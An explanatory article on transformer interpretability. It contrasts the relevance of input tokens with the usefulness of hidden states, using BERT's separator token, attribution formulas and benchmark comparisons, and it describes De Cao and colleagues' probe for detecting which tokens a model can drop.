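# Relevance of input tokens and usefulness of hidden states: two questions about a transformer's prediction

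## How a transformer turns tokens into hidden states

A transformer is a neural network that computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token in a text at each layer. Researchers explain a transformer's prediction either by the input tokens it depended on or by the hidden states that carried the information it needed, and the two explanations can disagree about the same position in the text. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case in a film review classifier based on the transformer BERT. Removing the separator token at the end of each review does not harm the prediction, but the hidden states that BERT computes at that position are among those the prediction needs most.

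BERT dates from 2018 and is small by present standards, but its architecture, the transformer, is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, calls the transformer the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Tokens, positions and embeddings

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) first splits a text, such as the short review "a dull but honest film", into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. It usually keeps a common word whole and splits a rare one into several tokens. It then adds two special tokens. [CLS], short for classification, starts every input. [SEP], the separator, ends the text and, when the input is a pair such as a question and a passage, also marks the boundary between the two.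 The review therefore becomes seven tokens: [CLS], a, dull, but, honest, film, [SEP].

Each token occupies a position, a numbered place in the sequence. Much of what follows depends on distinguishing the token from its position. For example, position 7 of the review holds [SEP], but if something else replaces [SEP], position 7 remains and the model still computes vectors there.

The model next replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. In BERT this is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token itself, the sentence it belongs to (first or second of a pair) and its position. The position vector is necessary because nothing else in the architecture encodes word order. In the smaller of the two published BERT models, which De Cao and colleagues used for sentiment, an embedding has 768 entries. The embedding at position $i$ is usually written $h_i^{(0)}$. At this stage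 the vector for "dull" contains no information about "honest" or any other word in the review.

### What one layer does

The smaller BERT has 12 layers. Each takes in seven vectors for this review and outputs seven new ones. The vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$, so the review has 84 hidden states, not counting its seven embeddings.

A layer has two steps. Attention comes first, and it is the only operation that makes one position depend on another, as *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out. At every position the layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ determines how much of the value at $j$ flows into position $i$. A function called softmax turns these products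 into positive weights that sum to one, and the result is a weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani et al. (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspect that very large products would make the softmax's gradients tiny and so slow training.

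Suppose attention at [SEP] drew on only three other positions, and the scaled products of the query at [SEP] with their keys were 2 for "dull", 1 for "honest" and 0 for "film". The weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result at [SEP] would be the sum of the three positions' values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices, and adds up their outputs. The smaller BERT has 12 heads per layer.

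The other step is a small feed-forward network, often called an MLP. It applies the same function at every position separately, so it can transform the information attention has brought to a position but cannot add information from other positions.

Both steps add their result to the existing vector. If we leave aside normalisation, a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a stable range, the update that Barez and colleagues give is, for one position,

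$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_n^{(l-1)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l)} = \tilde h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of positions. The attention term takes in the vectors at all of them, the MLP term only the one at $i$. Applied from the bottom up, the formula makes each hidden state the sum of the embedding at its position and everything that the layers so far have added there.

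A hidden state therefore need not mainly represent the token at its position. After a few layers, the vector at [SEP] may consist largely of information from the rest of the review. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) raises this as an objection to the familiar diagrams that draw attention as lines between words. The lines connect hidden states, which already mix information from several words.

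### Where the output comes from

To classify a text, BERT uses only the final hidden state at [CLS]. A learned matrix with one row per label turns $h_1^{(12)}$ into a score for each label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Devlin and colleagues first train BERT on unlabelled text to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence really followed another. They remark that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence at that point. It becomes one through fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents using the [CLS] vector as the standard design for BERT-style classifiers, but notes evidence that other positions and earlier layers hold useful information that this vector loses.

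What the model computes at [SEP] can affect the label only by reaching [CLS] through attention, either directly or through other positions. The state at [SEP] after layer 11 can still affect the label because the attention step in layer 12 uses it. After layer 12, the state at [SEP] can no longer affect the label, and neither can the state at any other position except [CLS].

In BERT, attention at every position draws on the whole sequence, but in a left-to-right model, such as those of the GPT family, attention at position $i$ draws only on positions 1 to $i$. The program enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. The model then uses the final hidden state at the last position, which can draw on the entire text, to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token (Ferrando, Sarti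 and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A token at the front could not summarise the text in such a model, because the hidden states at position 1 depend only on the first token.

Because a later token cannot change an earlier hidden state, the keys and values at past positions remain valid as the text grows. The model stores them for every layer in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them, so for each new token it computes only that token's query, key and value. It does not need to store past queries because, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains, the attention output at step $t$ involves the keys and values of all $t$ positions but only the newest query. The cache uses more memory with every token.

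A key and a value are each the hidden state multiplied by a matrix (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026). The cache therefore contains, in projected form, everything that later tokens can obtain from the hidden states at earlier positions. If an engineer deletes the entry for one position in one layer, later tokens can no longer access that position's hidden state in that layer, but the text and everything already computed stay the same.

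### The terms of attribution

Attribution means scoring parts of an input or of a model for their role in one prediction. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats scoring input features, training examples and internal components as one problem, and argues that the techniques are largely the same. This is true, but a score for the token [SEP] and a score for a hidden state at its position measure different things. Attribution is also a limited kind of explanation because, as Barez and colleagues put it, a score on an input token shows that the token matters but not how the model processes it.

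Erasure is the most direct way to get a relevance score. One removes a part, runs the model again, and calls the part irrelevant if the prediction stays the same. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this method to both input words and units inside a network, so researchers have studied the two levels together from early on.

Removing a token or a hidden state means replacing its vector with another, called the baseline. Cutting a token out of the sequence would shift every later token to a new position, and a hidden state cannot be cut out at all because the next layer needs a vector as input at that position. De Cao and colleagues learn the baseline from data. They object to the obvious choice, a vector of zeros, because it is suitable only if the zero vector carries no information for the model, which is not guaranteed.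 In their separator result, dropping [SEP] from the input therefore means replacing its embedding with a learned vector. The review keeps its seven positions, and BERT still computes twelve hidden states at the seventh.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property from another model's hidden states. A typical probe takes $h_i^{(l)}$ and predicts whether the word at position $i$ is a noun or a verb. If it succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the hidden state, but the larger model may not use it.

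Finally, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. A heat map of the film review that highlights "dull" looks sensible and one that highlights [SEP] looks broken, but neither impression is evidence of what BERT computed. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as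 a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail on some input.

### Three questions about one position

With these terms it is possible to separate three questions that the word "important" tends to blur.

Input relevance concerns whether the output depends on the token at position $i$. To test this, we replace the embedding $h_i^{(0)}$ with a baseline, recompute every layer, and compare the new output with the original. This comparison covers every route from the token to the output, including those where other positions pick up information about the token in an early layer and pass it on.

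State usefulness is whether the output depends on the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and it can differ from layer to layer. To test it, one keeps the input and everything up to layer $l$ intact, replaces only $h_i^{(l)}$, and recomputes the layers above. The separator at position 7 shows why state usefulness can differ from input relevance. If a baseline replaces the separator's embedding, position 7 can still collect information from the other six positions in the layers above, whereas replacing its state after layer 6 removes whatever that position had collected by then.

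Both of the tests above change something and run the model again. They can show that a token is dispensable, but not that anything inside the model marks it as dispensable. De Cao and colleagues use a probe to test whether this can be predicted from the model's own states, which they describe as asking what the model "knows" (their quotation marks) at a given layer. They apply the test to input tokens and also to hidden states, asking whether the states are "predictive of their own usefulness".

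The film review shows that this is a separate question. Every single-sentence review with "dull" at position 3 has the same embedding there, so a probe that reads only this embedding must give the same output for all of them, even though "dull" may determine the label in one review and be superfluous in another. The hidden state at that position can distinguish the two cases only after attention has added information from the other words.

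## What a relevance score on an input token measures

A token's input relevance is how much changing the token affects the output, summed over every route through the network. There are too many routes to follow one by one. In the review "a dull but honest film", information about "dull" can be at any of the seven positions after each of the first eleven layers before it reaches [CLS], so there are $7^{11}$, or about two billion, possible paths, even without counting attention heads. Attribution methods have several ways of reducing the combined effect to one number per token. In the formulas below, $f$ is the output to explain, such as BERT's score for the label "negative", and $x$ is the review's seven embeddings.

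### Four formulas

Leave-one-out takes the definition literally:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with token $i$ removed. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use it as the standard for judging faster methods, because it depends only on the model's outputs. Its drawback is cost, since every token requires a separate run of the model.

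Gradient times input estimates the same difference from the slope of $f$ at the actual input:

$$\mathrm{GI}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $b_i$ is the baseline for token $i$. If it is the zero vector, the formula is the input multiplied by the gradient. One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens. The estimate assumes that the slope of $f$ is constant between the input and the baseline, so it can be badly wrong when $f$ curves between them.

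Integrated gradients deal with the bend by averaging the slope over the whole distance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, moves all inputs together along a straight line from baseline to input and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then add up exactly to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. Each $x_i$ is a vector, so the dot product adds the scores of the vector's entries into one score for the token.

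The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. Start with every token at its baseline, restore the tokens one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when token $i$ returns. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

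where $N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are intact. Shapley values are complete too. The seven-token review has $2^7 = 128$ subsets to run, and every further token doubles the number, so for longer texts researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

If $f$ is linear, with weight vectors $w_i$, and all four methods use the same baseline, they all give token $i$ the score $w_i \cdot (x_i - b_i)$. Their disagreements come entirely from how inputs interact.

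### An example where the scores disagree

The function $y = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ can represent the verdict on a review with two damning words, either of which is enough to make the verdict negative. Both inputs are 1, with a baseline of 0 for each, and the output is $\min(1, 2) = 1$.

Leave-one-out sets $x_1$ to 0. The output is $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, as before, so $x_1$ scores 0, and by symmetry so does $x_2$. The gradient gives the same result for a different reason. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either input doesn't change the output, and both slopes and both products are 0.

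Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1, so that each equals $\alpha$ and the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, then 0 because the output is capped. The integral is therefore 0.5, and each input scores 0.5. The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can return. In either order, the first input to return raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each input also scores 0.5.

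With the same inputs and baseline, the product $y = x_1 x_2$ also outputs 1, but setting either input to 0 makes the output 0.

| Function at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

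An input is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if it produces the output alone. Each input is sufficient but not necessary in the capped sum, and necessary but not sufficient in the product. Leave-one-out measures necessity, so it distinguishes the two functions. But the output changes by 1 in both cases, while the leave-one-out scores add up to 0 for the capped sum and 2 for the product. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit between the inputs, so their scores add up to 1. Both methods give 0.5 and 0.5 for either function, so a reader can't tell from the scores whether removing one word would reverse the verdict or leave it unchanged.

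The function does use its inputs, despite the zeros in the first row, because setting both to 0 changes the output completely. De Cao and colleagues use the term "hindsight bias" for the corresponding mistake about a neural network, which is to conclude that the model did not use a token because the token can be removed.

Under any of these meanings, an input can get a non-zero score without being statistically associated with the target. Suppose the target is a signal, $x_1$ is that signal plus some noise, and $x_2$ is a separate reading of the same noise. A good model computes $x_1 - x_2$, so $x_2$ gets a non-zero score although it is unrelated to the signal on its own. *Explainable AI needs formalization* treats this as a fault in Shapley values, integrated gradients and many other methods, because users may take a high score as evidence that the variable is associated with the target.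 But the score is correct for anyone who wants to know what the model's prediction depended on, since the model needed $x_2$ to remove the noise from $x_1$.

### The choice of baseline

Every one of these scores compares the actual input with an alternative, or baseline, and changing the baseline can reverse the result. If the baseline in the capped sum is $-1$ instead of 0, leave-one-out compares $\min(1, 2) = 1$ with $\min(1, -1 + 1) = 0$, and each input goes from irrelevant to fully necessary. If the baseline is 0.5 for both inputs, the baseline output is already 1, the same as the actual output, so all four methods give both inputs a score of 0.

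A user can often name a sensible alternative to a number such as a temperature or an income, but it is much less clear what should replace a word. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests the zero embedding for text, which De Cao and colleagues replaced with a learned vector. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use the embedding of the padding token, a filler that programs add to make texts equally long. They experiment on models that read both images and text, and compare the probability of the model's response before and after this replacement.

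You et al. remove a token from BERT with the attention mask, which stops other positions from attending to the token's position. This is a larger intervention than replacing the token's embedding, because it hides the position in every layer, including whatever its hidden states have gathered from other words. Masking the [SEP] at the end of the film review would withhold all the information collected at position 7, whereas the position can still collect that information if only the embedding is replaced. A leave-one-out score for [SEP] could thus be large with masking and close to zero with replacement, and only replacement isolates the token.

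The model may also have never been trained on anything like the baseline, so that its output reflects the unfamiliar input more than the absence of a word. Steerling-8B, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by design. Unlike most language models, it has a mask symbol, and it learns to reconstruct texts in which that symbol has replaced some of the tokens. It therefore has a trained representation of "no information at this position", and masking a token produces a familiar kind of input.

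### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness and linearity, two properties that seem desirable. Linearity requires the scores for a weighted sum of models to be the weighted sum of their scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates it with the case of several models that vote on an answer. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that any complete and linear method can fail to do better than random guessing when someone uses its scores to infer how the model behaves, for example whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased somewhat. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

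For a function of one input, completeness forces the score to equal $f(x) - f(b)$, which doesn't determine the slope at $x$. Suppose $f$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. It may rise steadily and still be rising at $x$, or it may rise to 2 and then be falling at $x$. The score is 1 in both cases, although a small increase in $x$ raises the output in the first and lowers it in the second. For a sum of such functions, integrated gradients and Shapley values score each input separately in the same way. This ambiguity requires a model class rich enough to contain functions whose behavior near the input is independent of their behavior further away. If the model is known to be linear, the score does determine the slope.

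The theorem is about the worst case. It does not apply to leave-one-out or gradient times input, which are not complete, as the zeros for the capped sum show. A gradient still correctly describes the effect of very small changes. Someone with a definite question can also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and observe the answer. This is especially natural for text, where people usually want to know what happens without "dull" rather than what happens if its embedding moves by one percent. Given a baseline, one extra run answers that. The theorem is a stronger objection to computing one set of scores and reading several kinds of behaviour from it.

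### Token scores for language models

Running the model once more for each token takes a lot of compute when a prompt has thousands of tokens, so many recent methods compute scores in only one or two passes through the network. They trace the model's computation on the original input and change nothing. Their scores are therefore estimates of input relevance as defined above, and need checking against the effects of actually changing the input.

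AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique that starts with the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, require the total to stay constant from layer to layer. In a linear layer each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

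where $z_j$ is the value of unit $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit has added up contributions of 2 and 1 and holds relevance 6, its inputs get 4 and 2.

Attention needs further rules. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. A token can receive relevance both for the content its position supplied and for its part in determining the attention weights. AttnLRP then passes the weights' relevance back through the softmax, which it replaces with a linear approximation at the actual input. The approximation has a constant term, because a softmax outputs equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, and this term absorbs some of the relevance. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole procedure as gradient times input with a modified gradient, which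 explains why it takes about as much compute as one backward pass.

Under the equal split, an input's relevance can depend on the order in which the network multiplies. You et al. consider $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y = 24$. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 to each of the others. If it first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, then $x_1$ gets the 12. The function is the same in both cases, and leave-one-out with a baseline of 0 gives 24 to every input. They also compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which sends relevance only through the values and not through the attention weights. In a BERT sentiment classifier for short film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

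*Revisiting LRP* objects that existing LRP methods for transformers leave out positional encoding and so lose part of the relevance they are supposed to conserve. In BERT, the embedding of "dull" includes a vector for position 3, so some of the model's dependence on that embedding may be dependence on the word's position.

Information Flow Routes, from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treats the network as a graph. The nodes are the hidden states, and the edges are the vectors that attention and MLPs add to them. Each node is a sum $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and an edge is important in so far as its vector lies close to that sum:

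$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\ 0\big)$$

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y = (3, 1)$ is the sum of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the proximities are 3 and 1, so the edges get three quarters and one quarter of the importance. The algorithm works downwards from the final state and keeps only edges whose importance is above a threshold. It needs one forward pass. Ferrando and Voita report that it takes 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an algorithm that finds important parts by overwriting internal values and rerunning the model.

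*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes UNPACK, the newest of these methods. It relies on the fact that attention and MLPs can both be written as lookups, in which keys determine how strongly the component selects each stored value. UNPACK fixes these selection strengths as they were in the original run, which turns the model into a linear graph. It then divides the target word's score among the heads, MLPs and embedding that contributed to it. It divides each head's credit among the positions the head drew on, according to how much each added to the head's output, and splits each position's credit equally among whatever produced the query, the key and the value. UNPACK repeats this process until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

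UNPACK gives an input token a positive score if it counts toward a prediction and a negative score if it counts against it. For example, if a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", a model should continue with Mary, the name that occurs only once. On prompts like this, Chen and colleagues scored how much each occurrence of the repeated name, here John, contributed to predicting that name again. In Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, the first occurrence counted toward the prediction, with 33.9% of the total positive credit, while the second counted against it, with −29.3%.

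### The input-flipping test

To compare such methods, researchers rank the tokens by score and remove them cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. A good ranking makes the model's confidence fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The result is the area between the two confidence curves, which is about zero for a random ranking. Achtibat and colleagues ran this test on LLaMa 2-7b with film reviews, where AttnLRP got 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles, the areas were 10.93, 7.85, 4.05 and 0.18.

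Chen and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with 300 sentences, setting embeddings to zero and recording the probability of the word the model had originally predicted.

| Method | Area between the curves | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

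All four methods clearly beat chance, and the difference between the top two is too small to matter. The results also depend on which score a method distributes over the input tokens. GPT-2 gives its predicted word a raw score of around −100, and a method that distributes this negative number ranks the tokens in reverse. AttnLRP had a positive area in only 6% of sentences with the raw score, but in 99% once Chen and colleagues subtracted the average score of the whole vocabulary.

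Information Flow Routes does well here even though its token scores do not depend on which next word is being explained. Evidently, a method can do well on this test by finding tokens whose loss disrupts the model, without explaining why the model chose one word over another. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether scores change with the predicted word. They used prompts with three different names and measured the credit that the third name received for predicting itself and for predicting the second name. Information Flow Routes gave it 7.2% in both cases. AttnLRP gave it 54.5% for itself and −4.3% for the second name, and UNPACK gave it 23.9% and 8.7%.

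The order of the methods also varies across models. Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons about images in words before it answers. On MMStar, one of their six sets of visual questions, AttnLRP did slightly better than Information Flow Routes. Their own method, VTRACE, did better than both, largely because it adds up all the routes that pass through the words of the model's reasoning. In one example, the decisive evidence was an officer's cap. Among the image's 176 patches, the cap ranked 164th by its direct contribution alone, 51st by its strongest single path, and 2nd by the sum over all paths.

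Leave-one-out, the supposed standard, can also do poorly in the flipping test. On long film reviews, You and colleagues measured an area of 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. The reason is probably the same as in the capped sum. A long review often makes its verdict clear several times, so no single word is necessary and leave-one-out gives many decisive words a score near zero. The flipping test removes words cumulatively, so it eventually removes all the duplicates and favours methods that give each of them a share of the relevance. Because the flipping test and leave-one-out use different meanings of "relevant", a method that does well by one and badly by the other has not necessarily failed. Both also have the baseline problem. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the flipping test is sensitive to the replacement value and may present the model with unnatural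 inputs.

### Where the information was held

A token score relates an input token to the output without describing the computation between them. For leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values, this follows from implementation invariance, which most authors consider an advantage. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defines this property as the scores depending only on the mathematical function from input to output, since otherwise they might carry information about, for example, the architecture. Two networks could compute the same function even if one copies the relevant information from "dull" to [CLS] in the first layer and the other keeps it at position 3 until the last layer. Every implementation-invariant method must give "dull" the same score in both.

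AttnLRP, Information Flow Routes and UNPACK do compute quantities at intermediate points, and AttnLRP yields a relevance value for every hidden unit as a by-product. Adding these up into one score per token discards which layers and positions the credit passed through. This matters most for the separator, [SEP]. If BERT gathers information about "dull" at [SEP]'s position, position 7, and [CLS] later retrieves it from there, the token scores assign the credit for that route to "dull", where it began. [SEP] can therefore correctly score zero even though the label depends on the vectors computed at its position.

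## Whether the model already knows that a token can be dropped

Erasure identifies tokens that a model can do without, but the model may still have used them. De Cao and colleagues designed their probe to avoid mistaking these tokens for unused ones.

### From "removable" to "unused"

In its exact form, erasure searches for the largest set of tokens that one can remove together without changing the prediction. The few tokens left over serve as the explanation. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

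1. Without these tokens, the model makes the same prediction.
2. If a model makes the same prediction without some tokens, it did not use them when it made the original prediction.
3. Therefore the model did not use these tokens.

Anyone can check the first premise by running the model. The second premise is doubtful because the observation comes from a new run on a reduced input, while the conclusion is about the original run, in which the tokens were present. The two runs may reach the answer in different ways. Defining "use" as "need" would make the premise true, but the conclusion would then only repeat the observation.

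The name "hindsight bias" fits because the search tries subsets of the tokens until a small one reproduces the finished prediction, so its choice of what to drop depends on an answer the model did not yet have while it was processing the tokens. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) describes this as a form of overfitting. A search that optimises for one example will accept any smaller input that happens to give the same output.

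### Inputs reduced to nonsense

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed how many words can be removed without changing a model's prediction. Their procedure, input reduction, uses the gradient to estimate each word's importance. It repeatedly removes the word that seems least important and stops when another removal would change the prediction. Beam search, which follows several candidate removals at once, produced even shorter inputs. They tested models from before BERT on questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), on whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and on questions about an image (VQA). They shortened only the question, or in SNLI the second sentence. On average, 2.27 words remained in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA.

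One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still selected the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Crowd workers' score on SQuAD fell from 80.58 to 31.72 when the questions were reduced in this way. When they had to choose between a reduced question and one shortened at random to the same length, they chose each about half the time.

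In another example, the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph names the practice grounds of two teams. The first word removed is "Broncos". Without it, nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changes.

Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the models, which they say are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data and were never trained to give uncertain outputs on fragments. They therefore trained the models further to give uncertain outputs on reduced inputs. Accuracy on normal examples barely changed, while the average number of words left after reduction rose to 4.97 on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?".

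De Cao and colleagues blame hindsight bias, the mistake of inferring that a model didn't use a token because the token can be removed without changing the prediction. This explanation is compatible with the one based on overconfidence, but correcting a model's overconfidence would not remove hindsight bias. Their counting task shows that even a perfectly calibrated model can give the same, fully justified answer to a much smaller input.

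Short remnants of prompts also work on recent language models. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) pruned the worked examples in prompts until the examples looked like gibberish, and performance often improved. *Prompt Minimization* (Juston, Karim and colleagues, 2026) had language models rewrite prompts to between 4% and 25% of their original length on average, and the shorter prompts produced outputs with similar meaning.

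### A counting task with a known explanation

The task is to decide whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence, for example whether there are more 8s than 1s. De Cao and colleagues generated 10,000 examples with up to ten digits each and set aside a tenth for validation. Each position has a 50% chance of containing one of the two queried digits and otherwise contains one of the other eight. There are more than $10^{10}$ possible sequences, so a model can't succeed by memorising the training examples.

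The model is small. It represents the two queried digits and each digit of the sequence as vectors $p$, $q$ and $x_i$ with 64 entries each. A feed-forward layer then computes a hidden state of just two numbers at every position:

$$h_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{FFNN}([p;\,q;\,x_i])$$

A GRU, a kind of recurrent network, processes these states from left to right and updates a running state with each one. A linear layer turns the final running state into the answer. Accuracy on test data is above 99%.

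De Cao and colleagues derive the true explanation from this architecture. The feed-forward layer processes one position at a time, so it cannot count, which is why they chose it over a second recurrent layer. They plotted its states, which consist of two numbers each, and found separate groups for the first queried digit, the second queried digit and everything else, divided by straight lines. The feed-forward layer therefore filters, and the counting must happen in the recurrent network. An accurate answer requires the counts of both digits, so a faithful explanation gives equal weight to every occurrence of either. They did not check directly that the recurrent network counts, but it is hard to see how else the model could be right more than 99% of the time.

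The sequence 8, 3, 1, 8, 5, 8, 1 has three 8s and two 1s. If a removed digit counts as neither, exact erasure can drop every digit except one 8. The correct answer for the reduced sequence is still "yes", because it has more 8s than 1s. De Cao and colleagues found that the search reduced every example to a single digit.

Leave-one-out fails in a different way here. Removing any one of the 8s ties the count at two each and changes the answer, so each 8 gets a high score. Removing one of the 1s leaves the answer as "yes", so a 1 looks as irrelevant as the 3 or the 5, although the model had to count it. Erasure discards the 1s for a similar reason, since they are evidence against the answer and removing them can't overturn it.

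### How the input-mask probe works

The probe of De Cao and colleagues, like erasure, aims to remove as many tokens as possible while preserving the output. Unlike in erasure, a small network selects the tokens to remove, using only the model's hidden states up to a chosen layer $l$. The procedure for one input is as follows.

1. Run the model on the full input and store the output $y$ and the hidden states.
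2. At each layer $k$ from 0 (the embeddings) to $l$, a small network produces a vote $v_i^{(k)}$ for each token, where 0 means drop and any other value means keep.
3. Multiply the votes for each token: $z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{l} v_i^{(k)}$.
4. Replace the embeddings of the dropped tokens with a learned baseline vector $b$: $\hat x_i = z_i\,x_i + (1-z_i)\,b$.
5. Run the whole model again on $\hat x$ and compare the new output $\hat y$ with $y$.

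Because step 5 starts again from the embeddings, dropping a token removes all of its influence on the output, just as in a test of input relevance. The probe uses the hidden states only to decide which tokens to drop. If the probe at layer 6 drops "dull" from a film review and the output stays the same, then the states up to layer 6 were enough to predict that removing the word would not change the output.

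Because step 3 takes a product, a single vote of zero drops the token permanently. This suits the question of what the model has computed by layer $l$. Suppose the state after layer 3 shows that a token is superfluous, but later layers overwrite that information. A probe that read only layer 10 would miss it. With the product, the set of dropped tokens can only grow with depth, so one can say at which layer each token is dropped.

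The drawback of this convenience is that a token's score falls somewhat with depth by construction. The smaller BERT has 13 sets of vectors, counting the embeddings. If a token had a 95% probability of being kept at each set, it would be kept at all 13 only about half the time. A gradual fall in a token's score is therefore weaker evidence than a sudden drop at one layer.

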